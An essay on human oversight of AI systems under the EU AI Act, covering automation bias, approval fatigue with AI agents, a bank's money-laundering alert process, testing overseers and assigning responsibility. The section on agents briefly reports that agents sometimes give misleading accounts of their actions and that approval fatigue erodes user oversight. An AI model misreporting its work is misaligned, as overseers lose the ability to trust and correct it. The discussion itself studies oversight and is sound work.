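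Better explanations may also weaken accountability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that making a human-in-the-loop arrangement more explainable makes it harder to attribute responsibility clearly, and vice versa. This might happen at a bank, for example. If a loan officer could not tell why a score was low, the blame for a wrong refusal would fall mainly on whoever built or bought the system. If she had seen the reasons and accepted them, she would share the blame, but it would be hard to say how much of it was hers.

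### Awareness of bias as a legal duty

Article 14 of the AI Act names only one of these obstacles, automation bias, and paragraph 4(b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, no earlier provision of EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

Their main objection is that the duty falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls many of the other causes psychologists have identified, including workload, training, the working environment and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions. In the example of the bank employee, the software company could put a warning about automation bias on every screen, but only the bank could give her more than four minutes per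 file. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers have a duty too, which they derive from the rules on training and support in Article 26(2). This is a reasonable reading, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, and a bank facing a fine could use that in its defence.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat paragraph 4(b) as only a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. They would require measures that reduce the bias, since Article 14 demands *effective* oversight. That is the better interpretation, because a person can know about a bias and still have it. The experiments above give little reason to think that awareness alone would have protected the psychiatrists from bad advice.

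Efforts to prevent automation bias can also go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that overseers may start to discount good outputs, and that providers may even have an incentive to encourage this, because the Act names over-reliance but not under-reliance. Using the illustrative figures, suppose a warning makes the reviewer more suspicious, so that she corrects 50% of the errors instead of 40% but wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions instead of 3%. She now removes 25 errors but adds 47.5, leaving a total of 72.5 errors, more than before the warning.

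Enforcement would be difficult in any case. A single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful reviewer might have made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the work, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. An employee who confirmed 60 refusals in ten minutes would be hard to defend. The experts would also need to know which decisions were right, and sometimes nobody knows. If a hiring system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, an overseer who lets the result stand may have deferred to the system or judged, correctly or not, that the process was fair.

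### AI agents and approval fatigue

Individual review is easiest to imagine when a system produces one output, such as a score, and a person then decides. AI agents instead carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as web browsers and payment systems, with little direct human involvement. An agent that reorganises a company's files might take several hundred actions in an afternoon. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the current design and use of agents make people worse at overseeing them.

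One cause is that users who repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop looking closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request deserves a minute's thought, its user would spend more than three hours on approvals and lose much of the benefit of having the agent. The user also wants to get her own work done, which gives her a reason to say yes. This is an acute form of confusion of tasks, because the same person relies on the agent and checks it.

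Reviewing each step separately may not be enough. Copying a customer list and sending an email can both be routine, but emailing the list to an outsider is a serious breach. To catch such a breach, the user has to keep the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions in mind. Agents generate this information faster than people can read it, and they sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes automated tests.

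With agents, the balance between the two kinds of error differs from the loan example. Stopping an agent unnecessarily usually wastes a few minutes, while letting it delete the wrong database can do far more harm, so users should be willing to accept many needless interruptions to prevent one disaster. Approval fatigue makes them less willing to interrupt the agent.

Reviewers may miss more errors the longer they rely on AI. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as systems become more capable, and so are less prepared when they have to step in. They cite early evidence that people who rely on AI lose skills and think less critically, but some of it concerns tasks such as essay writing and some consists of developers' own reports, so it is uncertain how quickly a competent overseer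 of agents would lose her skills. Still, a developer who has not written code herself for a year would be a worrying choice to repair a system at short notice after her agent has broken it.

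## Sharing oversight across an organisation and testing whether it works

Maxwell ended his 2023 lecture with three recommendations for organisations that rely on human control. They should distinguish the purposes of that control and choose a form of control and performance indicators for each. They should divide tasks and responsibilities between human and machine, and between the teams that exercise different kinds of control. Finally, they should test the human and the machine as a team, using the indicators for errors, fair procedure and responsibility.

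Separating the tasks should stop each team from assuming that another is looking for bias. The person and the algorithm need to be tested together because a competent person with a good algorithm can do worse than the algorithm alone, as the psychiatrists in the 2021 experiment did.

The indicators need the most care, because employees work towards whatever their employer measures. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without a proper review. A bank that paid its analysts to close alerts quickly could expect similarly poor reviews. Maxwell's slides name no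 specific indicators, so an organisation that follows his advice has to choose its own.

### A bank's money-laundering alerts

Maxwell gave the lecture as part of a research project on explainable AI against money laundering, so banks are a natural example. They must look for signs that customers are disguising the proceeds of crime and report their suspicions to the authorities. Software usually picks out the payments, and people investigate them. At one bank in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), the investigators had training in interpreting the model's output, which showed the features that mattered most. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes a longer process of scoring, triage by an analyst, compliance review and a report to the national financial intelligence centre. In that design, the score never restricts an account automatically,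 and a person reviews every action against a customer.

The table applies Maxwell's five controls and three purposes to such a bank. The division of work and the measures are illustrative and do not come from him.

| Team | Task | Possible measure | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Choose the warning signs and the score that triggers an alert, and record why | Share of known laundering cases that the software flags, and false alerts per genuine one | Detecting errors, responsibility |
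| Auditors | Test the software and the analysts, and examine payments that raised no alert | Estimated number of missed cases, and differences in false alerts between customer groups | Detecting errors |
| Monitors | Watch the flow of alerts and suspend a faulty rule | Time from the start of a fault to the suspension | Detecting errors |
| Analysts | Investigate alerts with information the software lacks, then report or close them | Share of planted suspicious cases they report and of planted innocent cases they close | Detecting errors, responsibility |
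| Complaint handlers | Hear customers whose payments the bank has blocked, and lift mistaken blocks | Time until the customer reaches someone who can lift the block | Fair procedure, responsibility |

Suppose the software raises 2,000 alerts in a month, 100 of which deserve a report. The analysts report 90 of these and wrongly close the other 10. The auditors then examine 500 of the 10,000 payments that scored just below the alert threshold, and find that 10 are suspicious. At that rate, the software missed about 200 suspicious payments in this band, 20 times as many as the analysts missed, though with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 360. More training for the analysts would hardly help, and a bank that measured only their work would not discover the problem.

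Lowering the threshold would catch more genuine cases, but it would also send the other 9,800 payments in the band to the analysts. They would have six times as many alerts and only three times as many genuine cases. The designers' detection rate would improve, but the analysts would have less time for each file, so someone senior to both teams has to decide whether to lower the threshold.

The bank also has to divide the work between people and software. At the event where Maxwell spoke, Thomas Baudel described an IBM method that relies on the algorithm's confidence and reserves human work for tasks people do better, according to Télécom Paris. The bank might let the software close alerts it rates as almost certainly harmless and send the doubtful ones to analysts with the customer's file. Auditors would still have to check a sample of the automatic closures. They should also compare error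 rates between groups, as *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* recommends for rural and urban customers and for individuals and merchants.

Complaint handlers have the most awkward job because EU law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. A handler can listen to a customer's explanation of an odd payment but may be unable to say what the suspicion was. A short waiting time would show that customers get a hearing, but the hearing is hardly fair if they have to guess what suspicion they are answering.

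To test analysts and software together, the bank could hide old cases with known outcomes among the new alerts. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. It inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners immediately whether they spotted each one. The bank could compare the software alone, analysts without the score and analysts with it. It could also have some analysts record their view before seeing the score, since there is some evidence that this reduces over-reliance.

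### Explanations for different people

Maxwell and Dumas take a similar approach to explanations in their 2023 report for CERRE. They want designers to establish who needs an explanation, why, and under what conditions before choosing a technique. They distinguish four audiences: data science teams, the human operators of a system, the people affected by it, and regulators, judges or auditors. Their four operational contexts are design and testing, human-on-the-loop monitoring, human-in-the-loop review, and later challenges or investigations.

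In the bank, an analyst has to understand why the software rated a customer or payment high-risk before she sends a report to the authorities. She has little time, so she needs a local explanation with only the essential facts. An auditor looking for bias may have weeks and will want global information about the whole model, so the same document would not suit them both.

Maxwell and Dumas also find five purposes of explanations in EU and French law: contesting decisions, giving users more power and information, controlling a system's performance, evaluating individual results, and making public administration transparent. They combine purposes and audiences in a matrix that shows whether each explanation should be global, local or both. For software that searches a social media site for terrorist content, for instance, the operator needs a local explanation to evaluate an alert, while the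 person who posted the content needs both kinds to contest a removal.

The matrix shows where explanations are necessary, but not whether a particular explanation works. To test that, Maxwell and Dumas turn to user-centred design, a method from research on human-computer interaction. Designers study the users, their tasks and the applicable rules, then build a prototype. They watch people try to reach set goals with it, question them afterwards and revise it. Maxwell and Dumas list seven things to measure, including satisfaction, trust, understanding and performance. These measures can conflict, as they did with Bertrand's conversational explanations, so a bank that wants its analysts to catch errors should give performance far more weight than trust.

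They say that four or five users are sometimes enough for a reasonable assessment, though some tests need hundreds. Five analysts could reveal that a screen is confusing, but that is too few to establish an error rate. The method also aims for what works for most people. In a later presentation, Maxwell, Dumas and Kamath (2023) acknowledge a trade-off between serving the majority and serving people at either end of the bell curve. Designing for the majority is tolerable for trained analysts, whom the bank can select, but less so for customers, because those who struggle with a standard explanation have the same right to contest a decision as other customers.

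While the AI Act was still a draft, Maxwell and Dumas wanted it to mention local explanations as part of the provider's risk management, with the deployer adapting them where necessary. They also wanted the Commission to write guidelines on when explanations are required and how to make them meaningful, with one method for all the EU laws that require them. Standards bodies could then work out the details for uses such as fraud detection or medical diagnosis, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission body, could develop the design method. They asked regulators to take account of user tests, because officials who imagine themselves in the user's place may reach a different conclusion from real users. Following the method would not guarantee compliance, but it would help a company show that it had acted diligently, especially if it documented the options it rejected.

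The final Act partly addressed this. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. It does not prescribe a method for producing them, and Article 14 still requires only that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly.

### Approval before use

Maxwell's recommendations are for organisations that have already decided to use an algorithm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, begins before that decision. He surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agency leaders blame the employee who operates it.

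Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, a government agency has to justify the algorithm in writing. It must show that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes and that its use doesn't cross a red line, as he thinks facial recognition by police does. It must also consider how much the decision depends on discretion. Green would accept machine learning for pure predictions but not for decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency needs experiments showing that the combination improves decisions, ideally with laypeople and then with practitioners. In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body has to approve the plan. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's approval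 before they use surveillance technology.

Green and Maxwell disagree partly because they define "human oversight" differently. Green uses the term only for human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, while Maxwell would class the evaluation and monitoring that Green recommends as system-level control. Both want to test people and machines together. Green adds to Maxwell's account a presumption that oversight fails until someone proves that it works, and he would prohibit some systems however well people oversee them. A police force, for example, could meet every indicator for errors, procedure and responsibility while running a surveillance system that the city would have rejected.

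Green's proposal is harder to apply to a bank. No elected council approves a bank's software, and publishing the rules that trigger an alert would help launderers avoid them. The nearest equivalent would be a confidential review by the financial supervisor, though it would lack the public participation that Green values. His point about discretion applies to banks more easily. Ranking payments by risk is largely a matter of prediction, while closing someone's account means weighing the suspicion against the harm to a customer who may be innocent.

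The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. But most of its guidance, which it says is not a legal interpretation, concerns conditions inside the organisation. It says operators need enough time, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and the freedom to override it without fearing for their position. It also says external auditors should check how much operators rely on the system. One audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. A rate that high is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the officers were careless.

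The EDPS suggests a second reviewer for critical decisions. If the bank's second analyst sees the first one's conclusion, she can challenge its reasoning but may also be swayed by it. If both work independently, the bank can identify difficult cases from their disagreements, but all the work has to be done twice.

The guidance also reports an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. These findings support having auditors look for discrimination, preferably auditors from outside the bank, since its own auditors have the same employer as the analysts.

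### Room for a shared design in the AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 give organisations considerable freedom to divide oversight. Both refer to overseers in the plural, the provider and deployer can split the measures between them, and the deployer can organise its own staff. A lender could therefore let its analysts override individual credit scores and let the staff who monitor the system stop it entirely. It is less clear whether each overseer must have all five abilities in Article 14(4) or whether a team can share them. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" suggest that a team can, though a lender would be unwise to rely on this reading if an analyst cannot interpret a score.

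Articles 14 and 26 do not cover all five teams. Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use, so most of the designers' work falls under the Act's other requirements, and complaints fall mainly under the GDPR and Article 86. The money-laundering system is probably outside both articles, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not detecting money laundering. The bank would therefore be adopting the design voluntarily for that system, but it could reuse much of it for its credit scores.

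Neither article expressly requires anyone to test people and software together. The Act comes closest in the provider's general duties. According to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German technology association VDE, the provider must verify oversight measures within its risk management system and assess them in the technical documentation. A provider could do this by running an experiment or just by confirming that the stop button works.

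A European standard, EN 18229-1, is supposed to turn these duties into engineering and management practice. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still under development in February 2026. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so it could influence practice more than Article 14 itself. VDE expects the standard to give guidance on risk management, technical measures, the deployer's measures, remote biometric identification and the instructions for use, including the competence that overseers need. These instructions could specify which jobs a deployer has to fill, which would suit a shared design. But competent overseers can still miss errors, and VDE's outline has no separate topic for testing whether they catch them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission also plans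 guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, which could fill this gap.

### Who answers for a failure

Shared oversight may leave nobody answerable for a failure, even if everyone involved tells the truth about their part. Suppose a criminal moves two million euros through the bank. The designers say the auditors approved their threshold, the auditors say they tested only a sample, the monitors say they saw a normal number of alerts, and the analyst who closed the one relevant alert says the software gave it a low score.

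Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, think that effective oversight often has to be distributed, and that the organisation must then explicitly assign tasks with clear goals and responsibilities. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of a system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the software's performance. Maxwell similarly advises organisations to separate responsibilities as well as tasks.

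Allocating oversight helps only if people can later reconstruct what happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called "tracing", under which a system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. The bank would trace a failure to whoever set the threshold if the software never flagged the payments, or to the analyst if she closed the alert against clear evidence. The bank therefore has to record who changed a threshold, when and why, as the Rwandan proposal also requires.

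Responsibility is harder to assign when the failure lies between teams. The analyst may have closed the alert because a faulty rule had sent her 150 others that day and the monitors had not suspended the rule. The EDPS warns against scapegoating operators in such cases and recommends looking for the root cause, while Green wants the leaders who adopted the system to answer for its harms. Both are right, so one senior executive should answer for the whole arrangement and have the power to hire analysts or switch off the software. Responsibility would then be clearer than at a bank where a single reviewer with four minutes per file takes all the blame.

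### The cost of testing and the missing thresholds

Testing people is more expensive than inspecting software. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical tests in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has warned the overseers about automation bias, but neither fact shows that oversight works. In an empirical test, overseers supervise a system for a set time while researchers record which errors the overseers detect and whether they override the right outputs. Such a test requires specialists, its results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff.

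If analysts report 80% of 50 planted suspicious cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 400 planted cases, it falls to about 4 points. At 15 minutes per case, the smaller test takes 12.5 hours of analysts' time and the larger one 100 hours, plus the work of preparing the cases. A large bank can easily spare the staff for the larger test, but a lender with two compliance employees can't. The provider could carry out a large study for all its customers, and each deployer could add a small test with its own staff. Langer and colleagues also suggest saving effort by starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the result is unclear.

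The lack of agreed thresholds is a more serious problem. Nobody has decided whether catching 80% of errors is "effective" under Article 14. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if an organisation can justify it in hindsight. The EDPS also calls for standard metrics.

A comparison can partly replace a threshold. If the bank employs analysts to reduce errors, they and the software together should do better than the software alone, whatever the absolute figures are. The bank still has to decide how many innocent customers it is willing to investigate for each launderer it catches, because an experiment can't settle that. If it writes down that decision, the purpose of the review and the lowest acceptable result before the test begins, it can't change the purpose afterwards to suit the results.

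This does not work for fair procedure, which isn't meant to make decisions more accurate. A checklist may be better for hearings, because an auditor can tell from the files whether the customer spoke to someone, whether that person had the power to lift the block, and whether the bank gave whatever reasons the law allowed.
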